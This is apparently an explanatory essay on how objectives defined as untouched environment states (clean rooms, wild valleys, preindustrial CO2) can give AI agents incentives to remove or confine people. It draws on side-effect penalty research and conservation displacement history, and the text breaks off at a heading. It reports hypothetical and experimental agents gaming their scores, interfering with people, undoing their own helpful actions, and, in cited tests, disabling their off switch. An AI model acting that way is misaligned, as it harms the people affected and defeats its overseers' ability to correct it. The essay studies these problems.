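# Goals defined as pristine environment states, and the pressure they create to remove people

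## What is a pristine-state goal, and how could it push people out?

A pristine-state goal is an objective that an agent meets when a place matches a description of it as clean, natural or untouched. For example, someone might ask an artificial intelligence (AI) system to produce a spotless room, a valley without roads or a river in its old bed. If the description doesn't include people, then the people in the place, or the marks they leave on it, can count as deviations from the goal, and an agent may come closer to its goal by removing them. There is no established literature under this name. Research on side effects in AI describes the mechanism, while most of the experience with such goals comes from conservation social science, land management and environmental ethics. Applying a conclusion from one body of work to the other is an inference.

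Suppose a mountain reserve covers 100 square kilometres, and 1,200 herders live in it or graze animals there for part of the year. Its managers tell an AI agent to restore the valley to its natural state. The agent can commission works, put up fences, and issue or withdraw grazing permits. The managers have clean streams and more forest in mind. They don't want the herders gone, which is partly why they don't think to mention them.

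### From an instruction to a score

Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts, which includes robots, corporations, nations and even thermostats. He notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that an agent need not act on anyone else's behalf. An agent's objective, or goal, is what its owners score it on and what it tries to achieve. The specification is the written or coded form of the objective, and it may leave out things its author cares about. A state is a description of the world at one moment, as the agent represents it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the standard set-up, in which the agent receives the current state at each step, chooses an action, and receives a reward, a number that depends on the state and the action.

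Somebody has to turn "natural state" into a number. Suppose the managers divide the valley into 100 squares, each a kilometre across, and give a point for every square that looks like undisturbed mountain land in a satellite image. Herds, paths or smoke show up in 60 of the squares, so the valley scores 40.

A pristine-state goal specifies a condition of the environment. Russell describes a common design in which a system receives a goal criterion and a cost function, then searches for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that ends in a state meeting the criterion. How the system reaches that state matters only to the extent that the cost function penalizes it. For example, a cleaning robot in a family kitchen might have the goal that the floor is free of crumbs at eight in the evening. The robot can meet this goal by sweeping, but the goal would also be met if nobody ate in the kitchen any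 more.

Goals about a process or about someone's interests work differently. A robot with the process goal of sweeping after every meal has nothing to do in an empty kitchen, though if its owners reward it for each sweep, it has some reason to prefer more crumbs. A robot with the interest goal of keeping the kitchen pleasant for the family to cook in fails if the family is gone. For the valley, a process goal might be to let the river flood and the forest seed itself, and an interest goal might be to look after the herders, the wildlife and the towns downstream. In practice the distinction blurs, because anyone who wants to score an agent on interests will probably use some measurable condition as a proxy.

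### Three routes to pressure on people

The most direct specification lowers the score for each person in view. (The Human Footprint, a map index of human pressure on land, uses the opposite scale, so a denser population raises the figure, and a higher figure means a place is further from untouched.) A kitchen robot would count people directly if its designers had it compare the room with a photograph from the day before the family moved in and treat every difference, including a child at the table, as mess. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe a similar accident in South Korea, where a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor after mistaking it for dust. The fault was discovered only after the product went on sale in Asia. The robot treated part of a person as dirt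 because of a perception error, not because anyone had included hair in the definition of dirt.

Specifications probably count traces of people more often than people themselves. Few managers would write "no herders" into an objective, but plenty might write "no smoke, no tracks, no livestock". In the kitchen the traces are crumbs, and a robot that can lock the door at breakfast can easily prevent them. In the valley, the 60 marked squares keep the score at or below 40 until some of the traces go, however many trees the agent plants elsewhere. If the agent withdraws permits until all the herds and their keepers are crowded into five squares, and the other tracks grow over, the score rises to 95. The last five points require an empty valley. Most of the gain therefore comes from confining people, which a manager who watched only for expulsions would miss.

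In the remaining route, the goal doesn't mention people. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, observe that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" about the rest, so an agent will accept major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny advantage in its task. In their example, a robot knocks over a vase that is in its way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes bumping into humans among the things a box-moving robot should avoid without being told. A kitchen robot scored on speed and shine might mop with scalding water while a toddler crosses the floor. Saisubramanian and her co-authors give a milder case, a self-driving car that soaks pedestrians because driving fast through puddles is the best policy when only travel time counts. In the valley, the agent might take out an old weir to free the river and flood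 the herders' winter pasture. The agent gains nothing from the herders' loss, but its objective doesn't count that loss.

A change of this last sort is a side effect, meaning a change an agent causes that its task did not call for. Krakovna and colleagues separate side effects from intended effects with a pair of examples. An agent crossing a room can walk around a vase at the cost of a little time, whereas an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. They propose subtracting a penalty for disruption from the reward, large enough to outweigh the small gain from walking through the vase and too small to outweigh the large gain from breaking the eggs. (What the agent's disruption should be measured against, the baseline, is a difficult question of its own.)

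In the valley, if the specification leaves the herders out, flooding their pasture is a side effect, like breaking a vase, and a modest penalty may be enough to make the agent free the river another way. But if the specification counts herders or their traces as departures from the pristine state, removing them is part of the task, like breaking eggs for an omelette. A penalty designed to let the agent complete its task would then also let it remove them.

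### Pressure is not prediction

If removing people would raise the score, the objective creates pressure to remove them. This pressure depends on the objective and the place, and it exists even if no agent ever acts on it. Predicting that a particular system will remove people requires much more evidence.

Researchers have a formal way of stating the pressure. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, draw a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node, D, stands for the agent's decision, and another, U, for its utility, here the score. Let X be the number of herders in the valley. To find out whether the agent has an incentive to control X, one imagines that X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else that feeds into the score follows from the decision the agent actually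 made. If the expected score changes, then control over X matters to the agent. In symbols, with pa for what the agent observes before it decides, the condition is

E[U with X set as under d | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

and it has to hold, for every best policy, for some alternative d in some situation that can really arise. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call this an instrumental control incentive. A diagram allows one only if a chain of arrows runs from D through X to U.

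The three routes look like this when drawn out:

- People count directly: D → X → U.
- Their traces count: D → X → traces → U.
- The specification leaves them out: D → X, with no arrow onward from X to U.

In the last diagram, the agent can ruin the herders but has no incentive to. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) contains a matching result about intention. Under its formal definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Flooding the pasture would therefore be unintended harm. But the diagram changes if the herders can delay work on the weir by protesting. Their presence then affects the score, so the agent could have an incentive to ruin them even though the specification contained none.

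The formal test can show that an agent has an incentive to control the number of herders, but not whether the incentive is to remove them or keep them. That depends on the details of the score, because the inequality in the test has no direction. A chain of arrows also doesn't show the size of the effect. Carey and colleagues deliberately excluded incentives to bring about things an agent cannot affect. Under an earlier definition, a chess program had an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if the program had no way to cause the resignation. Under the newer definition, a valley agent that can only plant trees has no control incentive over the herders, however much their departure would raise its score.

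Predicting that an agent will actually remove people requires further assumptions. Carey and colleagues write that incentive analysis lets one "(imperfectly) predict" behaviour, assuming the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. A real system may fail to find the best policy, or may have picked up restraints in training that its written objective does not contain. Removing people also has to be the most attractive way to raise its score. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a robot rewarded for a room free of messes might disable its own vision or cover the messes with something it cannot see through. The valley agent could likewise tamper with the satellite images instead of removing the herders.

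### Russell's carbon dioxide example

Russell has given the best-known version of the worry, at the scale of the planet. In the *New York Times* in October, Russell (2019) imagined a superintelligent climate control system told to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial concentration, and asked what would follow if it "believes the solution is to reduce the human population to zero". He gave a spoken version on BBC Radio 4 around the time his book *Human Compatible* came out that year. Wells quotes him in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?* as saying that the system works out that "the easiest way is to get rid of all the human beings". He also suggested that if its designers ruled out killing, the machine might persuade people to have fewer children and reach the same result more slowly.

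This is pressure through traces, because a measure of carbon dioxide reflects people's emissions but does not count the people themselves. A reference state, meaning the conditions against which people judge a place, may itself have included people. The preindustrial world had hundreds of millions of inhabitants, but Russell's machine threatens their descendants because its specification keeps only that world's carbon dioxide level. Likewise, the herders' ancestors may have been in the valley in whatever year its managers regard as natural, but this does not protect the herders unless the specification includes them.

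Russell's example is limited as evidence because it is a thought experiment that stipulates a superintelligent machine with the means to act. It also depends heavily on removing people being the "easiest" solution. If emissions stopped tomorrow, a large share of the added carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries, so a system that had to work quickly would need to pull the gas out of the atmosphere anyway, and people might be useful for building the equipment. The example shows that the objective does not rule out removing people. Whether a capable machine would do so depends on how difficult each option would be, which Russell does not specify.

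### Displacement, and what institutions can show

People can be displaced without being forced off their land. The World Bank's *ESS5* (2018), its standard and guidance on land and resettlement for the projects it finances, distinguishes physical from economic displacement. Physical displacement is relocation or the loss of residential land or shelter. Economic displacement is the loss of land, assets or access to them that deprives people of income or livelihood. *ESS5* treats resettlement as involuntary when the people affected have no right to refuse it. It covers people who use land without legal title, as well as new enforcement of a previously unenforced rule. It exempts limits that a community freely sets on its own use of common resources.

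Brockington and Igoe (2006), in *Eviction for Conservation*, make the same distinction and describe people who still live beside a park but can no longer gather firewood there, hunt, or walk across it to their farms. In the valley, an agent could likewise displace all 1,200 residents, including seasonal users, by crowding the herds into five squares, without moving anyone out of a house.

Human institutions have pursued pristine-state goals for far longer than any AI system has. Russell's definition of an agent includes nations and corporations, and the NZ Herald quotes him describing the fossil fuel industry, with its fixed objective of profit, as "a machine that has human components but functions as a machine". A park authority with orders to keep land wild fits that description at least as well. How such authorities treated residents is therefore evidence about what happens when powerful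 institutions pursue these goals. Brockington and Igoe found reports of relocation from over 180 protected areas.

The main problem with the analogy is that institutions have mixed motives. Protected areas bring in jobs and income, protect the water and soil that farming relies on, and give governments national symbols, so a state that clears a valley may want tourists or prestige at least as much as wilderness. Brockington and Igoe themselves ask how much of the anger at parks comes from conservation alone and how much from several forces acting together. The record of evictions may therefore overstate the pressure that a pristine-state goal creates by itself, though it can also understate it, because officials who know the families sometimes delay removing them.

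## Why do measures of naturalness count people as damage?

Conservation scientists already publish several scores for "natural state" that the managers of the valley could use. The best known is the Human Footprint, which rates human pressure from 0 to 50 on every square kilometre of land outside Antarctica. *Global terrestrial Human Footprint maps for 1993 and 2009* (Venter, Sanderson and colleagues, 2016) defines pressures as "actions taken by humans with the potential to harm nature". Its list of pressures includes population density, so people add to an area's score just by living there.

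### Eight pressures and a logarithm

Each square gets points from eight data layers. Built-up land scores 10, intensive cropland 7 and pasture up to 4. Population density and night-time lights can add up to 10 each. A road adds 8 within half a kilometre on either side, then 4, fading out over 15 kilometres, because roads let in hunters and other visitors. A railway adds 8, and a navigable river or coast up to 4. A square can count as only one of built-up land, cropland or pasture, so the maximum score is 10 + 10 + 10 + 8 + 8 + 4 = 50. The weights follow Sanderson, Jaiteh and colleagues' (2002) estimates for the first version of the map, in *The human footprint and the last of the wild*.

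For a population density of d people per square kilometre, the score is

3.333 × log10(d + 1)

and it stays at 10 from 1,000 people upwards. (Venter and colleagues print only "log", but the formula reaches 10 at that density only in base 10.) They give two reasons for counting people at all. Hunting, disturbance and the killing of unwanted species mostly happen near where people live. And even sparse populations with simple technology have had large effects, such as the loss of big animals after people first settled a region. The shape of the curve has less behind it. The authors present it as an assumption that pressure grows with the logarithm of density and saturates at 1,000 people.

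Pasture is on the list because it covers 22% of the world's land, more than any other direct pressure, and because grazing often degrades land through fencing, heavy browsing, compacted soil, invasive grasses and altered fire patterns. A square gets 4 points if it is all pasture and proportionally fewer if it is partly pasture, regardless of how well the owners look after the land.

The valley has 1,200 herders on 100 square kilometres, or 12 people per square kilometre, which scores 3.333 × log10(13), or about 3.7. If their herds graze the whole valley, pasture adds 4, for a total of 7.7, whereas an empty valley scores 0. *Sixteen years of change in the global terrestrial human footprint* (2016), a companion paper by the same team, gives 6.16 as the average for the world's land in 2009. So a valley with no roads or electric light scores worse than the average square kilometre of land, although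 that average includes sparsely populated places such as the Sahara and the tundra.

The published maps would show an eviction only in part. The population layer comes from censuses, so it could miss herders counted in a town elsewhere. The pasture layer dates from 2000 and hardly changes between editions. An agent scored on these maps could remove all the livestock from the valley without improving its score, whereas moving the people would affect the score after the next census.

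### Whose departure counts most

A logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens. Removing all 9 residents from one square lowers its score by 3.33, while removing 9 of the 999 residents from another lowers its score by about 0.013. The reduction is some 250 times larger in the sparsely settled square. A system that minimised this score would therefore get the largest reduction per person removed from sparsely populated land, where herders and foragers tend to live, and would have almost no reason to move anyone out of a city.

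Under this curve, emptying squares completely also improves the score more than thinning them out. In a square with 12 people, the first departure lowers the score by 0.12 points and the last lowers it by 1.00. Suppose the agent's score is the average over the whole valley, which is how Venter and colleagues summarise regions. Sending away half the herders from every square lowers the average population score from 3.7 to 2.8. Crowding all 1,200 into five squares lowers it to 0.4 without removing anyone from the valley. Packing them into a single square, where the score stops rising at 1,000 people, lowers it to 0.1. The managers' simple count of unmarked squares also rewarded crowding, which could be blamed on its crude design, but here the reward follows from a standard formula.

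The curve reflects a sensible ecological idea, that the first settlers in an empty region probably change it more than one extra household changes a suburb. But those changes don't reverse when the last people leave. If people hunted out the valley's large animals centuries ago, the animals won't come back just because the last family has left.

The logarithm also affects how much the footprint appears to grow. Venter and colleagues report that between 1993 and 2009 the human population grew by 23% and the economy by 153%, while the footprint grew by only 9%. They interpret this as a sign that people are using land more efficiently. That may be right, but the logarithm explains some of the gap, since 23% more people in every square would raise the population score by at most 0.3 points.

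### Where wilderness begins

Later papers turn the score into categories. *Change in Terrestrial Human Footprint Drives Continued Loss of Intact Ecosystems* (Williams, Venter and colleagues, 2020) classifies land as wilderness if it scores below 1, intact if it scores below 4, and highly modified if it scores 4 or more. *A global record of annual terrestrial Human Footprint dataset* uses the same cut-offs. Other papers use different ones. In *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*, wilderness generally requires a score of zero, and in *Matrix condition mediates the effects of habitat fragmentation on species extinction risk*, a score of 3 or more counts as high pressure. The table converts each cut-off into the number of residents it allows in a square with no roads, lights, crops or livestock.

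| Category | Score | Residents allowed per km² | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilderness (strict) | 0 | None | *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* |
| Wilderness | Under 1 | Fewer than 1 | Williams and colleagues |
| Below high pressure | Under 3 | Up to 6 | *Matrix condition* |
| Intact | Under 4 | Up to 14 | Williams and colleagues |

The valley would therefore count as intact if the herders kept no animals, and as highly modified once pasture covered more than about 7% of it. Williams and colleagues defend the threshold of 4 on the grounds that it equals the score for full pasture and that earlier research found that species' extinction risk rises sharply above it.

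They also write that their wilderness category "does not exclude indigenous peoples and communities", who have lived in such areas for millennia. Under the formula, this is true only at very low population densities. Fifty foragers who range over 500 square kilometres score about 0.14, well within the category, if the census data spread them evenly. But one resident in a square kilometre scores 1.003, so any square containing a village falls outside the category.

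One of their rules weakens the incentive to evict people. Williams and colleagues assume that land can't become wilderness again after losing that status, so if a square's score falls back below 1, they record it as exactly 1. Emptying the valley could earn it the label "intact" but never "wilderness". The same rule strengthens the incentive to keep people from settling on land that still scores below 1, because that land would permanently lose the wilderness label.

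### A map is not an objective

In fairness, these scientists were measuring something and had not been asked for an objective. Venter and colleagues state that the Human Footprint measures pressure on nature, not the resulting state of nature. Whether land recovers once people leave is an empirical question that can't be answered from the score. The Human Footprint does fairly well as a measure of pressure. Venter and colleagues compared the 2009 map with detailed images of 3,114 sample squares, and the scores from the map and the images were within 20% of each other for 88.5% of the squares. Most of the larger errors were pressures missing from the map.

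Sanderson and colleagues, who made the first human footprint map, were not hostile to people. They called human beings "stewards of nature, whether we like it or not", though their scoring gives no credit for stewardship. In *The Human Footprint*, a NASA article about the map, Ruth DeFries of the University of Maryland points out that people need cropland for food and cities to live in, and asks for a way to weigh those benefits against the damage.

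But the mapmakers wanted people to act on the numbers. Marc Levy, who worked on the first map, complained to NASA that poverty and literacy had clear numerical targets while "biodiversity benchmarks have been very vague". Venter and colleagues expected the later maps to help people make conservation decisions and track progress toward policy commitments. Their companion paper found that only 3% of the area of biodiversity hotspots, regions with many plants found nowhere else and little natural vegetation left, was free of human pressure. It concluded that maintaining biodiversity would take extensive restoration "to remove and mitigate existing pressures". Williams and colleagues urged governments to write targets for intact land into the global biodiversity agreement then under negotiation. *Global 100m Terrestrial Human Footprint (HFP-100) v1.2* (Gassert, Venter and colleagues, 2023) provides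 yearly maps at a resolution of 100 metres, fine enough to follow a single valley. None of these proposals calls for removing anyone, but if an official has to show that the number is falling, the measure has become an objective, and the "existing pressures" it adds up include residents.

The pressure to displace people depends largely on whether someone uses the score to choose places or to change them. A government that looks for land with hardly anyone on it, and then keeps roads out, doesn't have to move people. Eric Sanderson, the lead author of the first map, made a version of this argument to NASA, saying that protecting places that are already wild is practical because fewer people and less infrastructure mean less conflict. The pressure appears when the government gets credit for lowering the score of a place where people live.

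### Wilderness and rivers in law

The U.S. *Wilderness Act* (1964) put the same idea into American law decades before the first footprint map. It describes wilderness as land "where man himself is a visitor who does not remain", and further defines it as land "without permanent improvements or human habitation". This definition excludes inhabited land entirely, whereas a resident adds only a few points to the land's Human Footprint score.

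Congress applied the definition only to federal land. The Act also preserves existing private rights and, in national forests, allows livestock grazing established before the Act to continue under reasonable regulations. The herders could therefore keep their animals in an American wilderness, but could not live there unless they owned land inside it.

The Act requires the agencies to preserve "wilderness character", and the definition became more like a score when they had to show that they were doing so. *Keeping It Wild 2* (Landres, Barns and colleagues, 2015) sets out a monitoring strategy for the four federal agencies that together manage about 109 million acres (440,000 square kilometres) of wilderness. It splits wilderness character into five qualities, and managers report every five years whether each is improving, stable or declining.

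People lower the result in several ways. Privately owned plots surrounded by wilderness count against the "undeveloped" quality, which improves if the government buys out the owner or the owner agrees to limits on building. Meeting other visitors counts against solitude. The acreage of active grazing allotments is a suggested measure of harm to ecological processes, even though Congress expressly allowed the grazing to continue. An occupied house also lowers the result, but cliff dwellings and pit houses that Indigenous people built before modern settlement don't count as development, and managers may list them as features of value whose decay lowers the result.

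This strategy, which its authors note is not agency policy, also penalizes intervention, which the Human Footprint does not. One of its five qualities, "untrammeled", declines when managers take more significant actions to manipulate the environment, including well-meant ones such as restoring an old mine site. Landres and colleagues also advise against using the "natural" quality to push an ecosystem toward a past condition. An agent judged this way would lose points for removing a weir or replanting a hillside. It would probably lose none for cancelling a grazing permit, because that acts on people rather than on the land.

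European water law uses a similar yardstick but has a different objective. The European Union's *Directive 2000/60/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2000), usually known as the Water Framework Directive, has five grades for the ecological status of natural surface waters: high, good, moderate, poor and bad. The grade depends on how far a river or lake deviates from what is normal for its type under "undisturbed conditions". High status allows no human alteration or only very minor changes. A river is bad if large portions of the plant and animal communities it would normally hold are missing. The number of people living nearby is not part of the grade. People affect it only through traces such as nutrients, dams or missing age groups of fish. The herders might improve their river's grade by fencing their livestock away from the bank.

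The law sets European Union member states a target of at least good status, one step below high. It also lets them set lower objectives where good status would be infeasible or unreasonably expensive, and it treats "heavily modified" waters as a separate category. Its purposes include supplying people with enough water. An agent with this objective could stop at "good", which leaves room for a farmed valley. An agent told to get as close as possible to undisturbed conditions would have no such stopping point, even if it used the same measurements.

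### The argument over wilderness

Historians were criticising the idea behind these measures before the first Human Footprint map came out. In *Radical American Environmentalism and Wilderness Preservation* (1989), the Indian historian Ramachandra Guha defended people displaced by reserves and criticised deep ecology, a movement that values nature for its own sake and gives priority to wilderness. Guha argued that in a country as densely populated and long settled as India, setting land aside as wilderness transfers resources from the poor to the rich. His main example was Project Tiger, a network of reserves that displaced villages and set the interests of the tiger against those of peasants living in and around the reserves. He also thought that preserving wilderness did little about the main causes of ecological damage, which he took to be overconsumption by rich countries and urban elites,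 and militarisation.

Part of this criticism applies to the Human Footprint, because the map records pressure where it falls, not where the demand comes from. A herder's grazing counts against the herder's own valley, while pasture for Amazon beef eaten in Europe counts against the Amazon. Venter and colleagues tested whether trade explained why some fast-growing economies had reduced their footprint while others had not. Across 73 countries it didn't appear to, and the countries that improved were on average net exporters of farm and forest products. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, though the test compared countries and not the rich and poor within them.

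In *The Trouble with Wilderness* (1995), the American environmental historian William Cronon criticized the idea of wilderness itself. He argued that Americans had once thought of wilderness as waste, and learned to revere it through Romantic ideas of the sublime and nostalgia for the frontier. The land they came to admire as empty was often land from which the government had removed Native people. Cronon's deeper objection was that the ideal places people entirely outside nature. If nature dies when people enter it, he wrote, then "the only way to save nature is to kill ourselves". He meant this to show that the premise was absurd, but an agent that took the premise as its objective would have no way of noticing the absurdity. Cronon did not oppose protecting wild land, but he worried that people who saw nature only in empty places would neglect the places where they lived.

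Defenders of wilderness answered both men. David Johns, in *The Relevance of Deep Ecology to the Third World* (1990), agreed that Guha had much to teach about the problems of preservation in poor countries, but thought he was wrong to reject wilderness protection as a global strategy. The historian Samuel Hays replied in 1996 that Cronon was discussing an abstract idea, while campaigners had spent decades defending particular places from development. The ecologist Donald Waller, in *Getting Back to the Right Nature* (1998), argued that wildness is biological as well as cultural, because large areas with little disturbance sustain species and processes that gardens and farms can't.

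Waller's point seems right, and a map that ignored people would be a poor guide to where those species can survive. But the point supports protecting the species and processes themselves. The absence of people is only a proxy for their condition, and a measure of that absence can improve when their condition does not. In the valley, the Human Footprint would fall by 3.7 as soon as a census recorded that the herders had gone, whether or not any trees had grown.

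## What does an agent do when told to keep things as they were?

The managers of the valley may worry about what an agent would do to raise its score, and tell it to restore the valley but otherwise keep things as they were. Amodei and colleagues presented this idea as a research problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, though they credit earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents". No designer can list everything a robot should leave alone, so they proposed a penalty on changing the environment at all. They reasoned that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an accidental change is more likely to be bad than good.

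"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also identifies a flaw in the simplest version, a penalty that grows with the distance between the present state and the initial one. An agent given this penalty "will resist any other source of change", including the actions of other agents, who in the valley are the herders.

### Baselines and deviations

Krakovna and colleagues split such a penalty into separate parts that a designer can choose independently. At each step the agent receives

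total reward = task reward − β × d(s; b)

where s is the state its action leads to, b is the baseline, d measures how far s deviates from b, and β sets how heavily the deviation counts. They compare three baselines:

- The starting state is the state of the world when the agent began work.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since then.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

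Suppose a herder builds a barn in the agent's third year, the agent plants trees in the fourth, and someone computes the penalty in the fifth. The starting state has neither. The inaction baseline has the barn, because the herder would have built it anyway. The stepwise baseline has both. So the barn counts as a deviation only if the designer chose the starting state as the baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues begin by measuring deviation by reachability. If the agent needs N steps to get from state x to state y by the best route, then R(x; y) is γ^N, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If chance plays a part, R is the expected value of γ^N. With γ = 1, R is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it can't. The unreachability measure, 1 − R(s; b), is how hard it would be to get from the current state s back to the baseline b. Its weakness is that it equals 1 once the agent has done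 anything irreversible, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred.

Relative reachability fixes this by asking how many states the agent has lost access to:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed the stepwise baseline and another measure, attainable utility, which replaces the states with a set of reward functions. For each function, V is the most reward the agent could collect from a given state, and the measure is the average of |V(b) − V(s)| over the set. Turner and colleagues drew their reward functions at random and found that as few as five could make an agent careful. All of these measures depend on what the agent can still do, not on what the residents can still do, though some later proposals base the penalty on other people's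 options.

### A dish on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues used a tiny simulated restaurant to test whether an agent interferes, meaning that it prevents or reverses changes made by people or nature. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. If it steps onto the dish's square on the way, it moves the dish off the belt. It can reach the goal in the same number of steps whether or not it moves the dish, and neither the dish nor the person is part of its task.

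The agent trained for 10,000 episodes using tabular Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of estimated long-run rewards for each action in each state. It acted at random at first, gradually less so over the first 9,000 episodes, and not at all during the last 1,000. The researchers averaged their results over 20 runs, each with different random numbers. They judged performance by a score hidden from the agent, scaled so that 1 was the best possible behaviour and 0 meant taking the dish.

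With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8. Both routes gave the same reward, and it mostly left the dish alone. With a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty measured from the starting state, it scored 0 because it took the dish away before the person could eat. With every penalty that used either kind of inaction baseline, it scored close to 1. So the starting-state penalties, which the researchers had added for safety, made the agent treat the person worse than it did with no penalty.

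For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best hidden score. Even the best value failed, probably because the layout let the agent take the dish without losing any reward, so any β above zero could be enough to make it do so.

Penalizing unreachability of the starting state did not cause interference, but only because the penalty had no effect on the agent's choices. The agent could never return to the starting state, presumably because the belt runs only one way, so the penalty stayed at its maximum of 1 whatever the agent did.

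Turner and colleagues found interference in a different small world, where a pallet moves toward a person and the agent can block it. An agent with no penalty ignored the pallet, but an agent penalized for changes in attainable utility from the starting state went out of its way to stop it. They also built a world in which a person paces across the agent's path and disappears on contact. There the agent with the starting-state penalty behaved better, going around the person, while the agent without a penalty walked into them. Penalizing changes from a starting state that includes a person can therefore keep the agent from removing the person, but it can also give the agent a reason to block things from reaching them.

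### The same choice with three states

A simplified version with only three states shows where the incentive comes from. The dish is on the belt, off the belt, or eaten. The agent can take the dish off the belt and put it back, eating it is irreversible, and γ = 1. All three states are reachable until the person eats the dish, after which only "eaten" is reachable.

The starting state is "on the belt". If the person eats the dish, the relative reachability penalty (before multiplying by β) is

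(1/3) × [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 2/3

If the agent takes the dish away, it loses access to nothing and the penalty is 0. This avoids a penalty of β × 2/3, so the agent will take the dish whenever the detour reduces its reward by less than that. An inaction baseline uses "eaten" as the comparison state, because the dish would have been eaten if the agent had done nothing.

| Baseline | Measure | Person eats the dish | Agent takes it away |
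|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Relative reachability | 2/3 | 0 |
| Starting state | Unreachability | 1 | 0 |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction | Relative reachability, counting gains as well as losses | 0 | 2/3 |

Unreachability does cause interference here, because this time the agent can restore the starting state. If the dish could never go back on the belt, both outcomes would make two of the three states unreachable, and relative reachability would be 2/3 either way. The simulated restaurant has many more than three states, and probably more of them stayed reachable while the dish existed.

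The inaction rows show that ordinary relative reachability assigns the same penalty to leaving the dish and taking it, because it counts only losses. The experiment's near-perfect scores hide this. The agent leaves the person alone only if it has no other reason to take the dish. With γ below 1, taking the dish would incur a small penalty, because "eaten" would then be some steps further away. If gains count as well, taking the dish incurs the same penalty that letting the person eat it did before.

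Turner and colleagues had another reason for penalizing gains as well as losses. An agent penalized only for losses can disable its off switch without penalty, since staying on preserves its options, and in their tests such agents did disable it. But penalizing gains also penalizes improvements, which is awkward in a valley that the managers want restored.

### Offsetting

The inaction baseline has its own fault, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another of their small worlds, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The agent should take the vase off and stop. With an inaction baseline and γ below 1, it took the vase off, collected its points, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so leaving it intact would have brought a penalty at every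 remaining step. If the managers of the valley reward an agent for moving the herders' hay out of the path of a flood, the same penalty gives it a reason to put the hay back once it has the reward.

The stepwise baseline removes this incentive. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing for a step leaves it safe, so the baseline also includes an intact vase and the agent has nothing to undo. All the stepwise penalties did well in the vase world.

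But if the baseline is updated as the agent acts, the comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the baseline also includes the breakage, so the comparison shows no difference. Designers therefore add rollouts, which simulate doing nothing from both the agent's current state and the baseline state, and compare the results.

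Rollouts don't prevent every side effect either. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase once, when it opens the door. After that, the vase breaks by default, so closing the door wouldn't reduce the penalty, and the agent leaves it open. In the valley, an agent that opened a pasture gate to let in a digger would likewise have no reason to shut it before the sheep got out.

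### Credit only for what was possible anyway

In the same 2020 paper, Krakovna and her co-authors try to explain why side effects matter. They argue that someone may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. So they give the agent a bonus for how well it could carry out a future task, drawn at random from the states someone might want it to reach. Breaking a vase lowers the bonus, because no later task can use the vase.

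On its own, the bonus produces interference. They show this with a world that slides by default from state 0 to state 1 and can't go back, though the agent can hold it at 0. If F(0) and F(1) are the chances that the future task will call for each state, the agent gains by holding the world still whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ) × F(1)

With γ = 0.99, an agent that keeps its options open will nearly always prefer to stop the slide. The exception is when people are at least 100 times as likely to want state 1 as state 0.

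The proposed remedy adds an imaginary reference agent that does nothing while the real agent works. Both then attempt the future task, and the real agent gets credit only once both have finished. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the credit is γ^max(n, n′). The real agent therefore gains nothing by saving the sushi, because in the reference agent's world the person has eaten it, and the reference agent can never finish a task that needs it.

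The paper also formally defines an interference incentive. With the task reward set to zero, so that only the bonus is left, the incentive exists if some course of action earns more than the default of doing nothing. In a deterministic environment, where chance plays no part, the new bonus never creates this incentive. This is because max(n, n′) is never smaller than n′, so the credit can't exceed γ^n′, which is what the agent gets by following the default.

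In another layout of the sushi restaurant, interfering meant taking a longer path. When the bonus was computed exactly, the agent with the plain bonus still took the dish in every episode, while the agent whose bonus also used a reference agent never did. When a small neural network estimated the bonus instead, they interfered an average of 0.64 and 0.05 times per episode, respectively. Side effects were harder to avoid in larger worlds. In the largest, the agent had to collect three coins without pushing three boxes into places from which it couldn't recover them. The exact method ran out of memory there, and the network version still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no bonus.

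The guarantee doesn't extend to environments where events are partly random. Krakovna and her co-authors imagine a person who walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone on those occasions and avoid breaking the vase itself the rest of the time. To do this, it must compare what happens with what would have happened without it on that particular occasion, and they don't know how to make that comparison outside a simulation. Nobody can rerun a year in a real valley with the same weather and herders but no agent.

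### When doing nothing does harm

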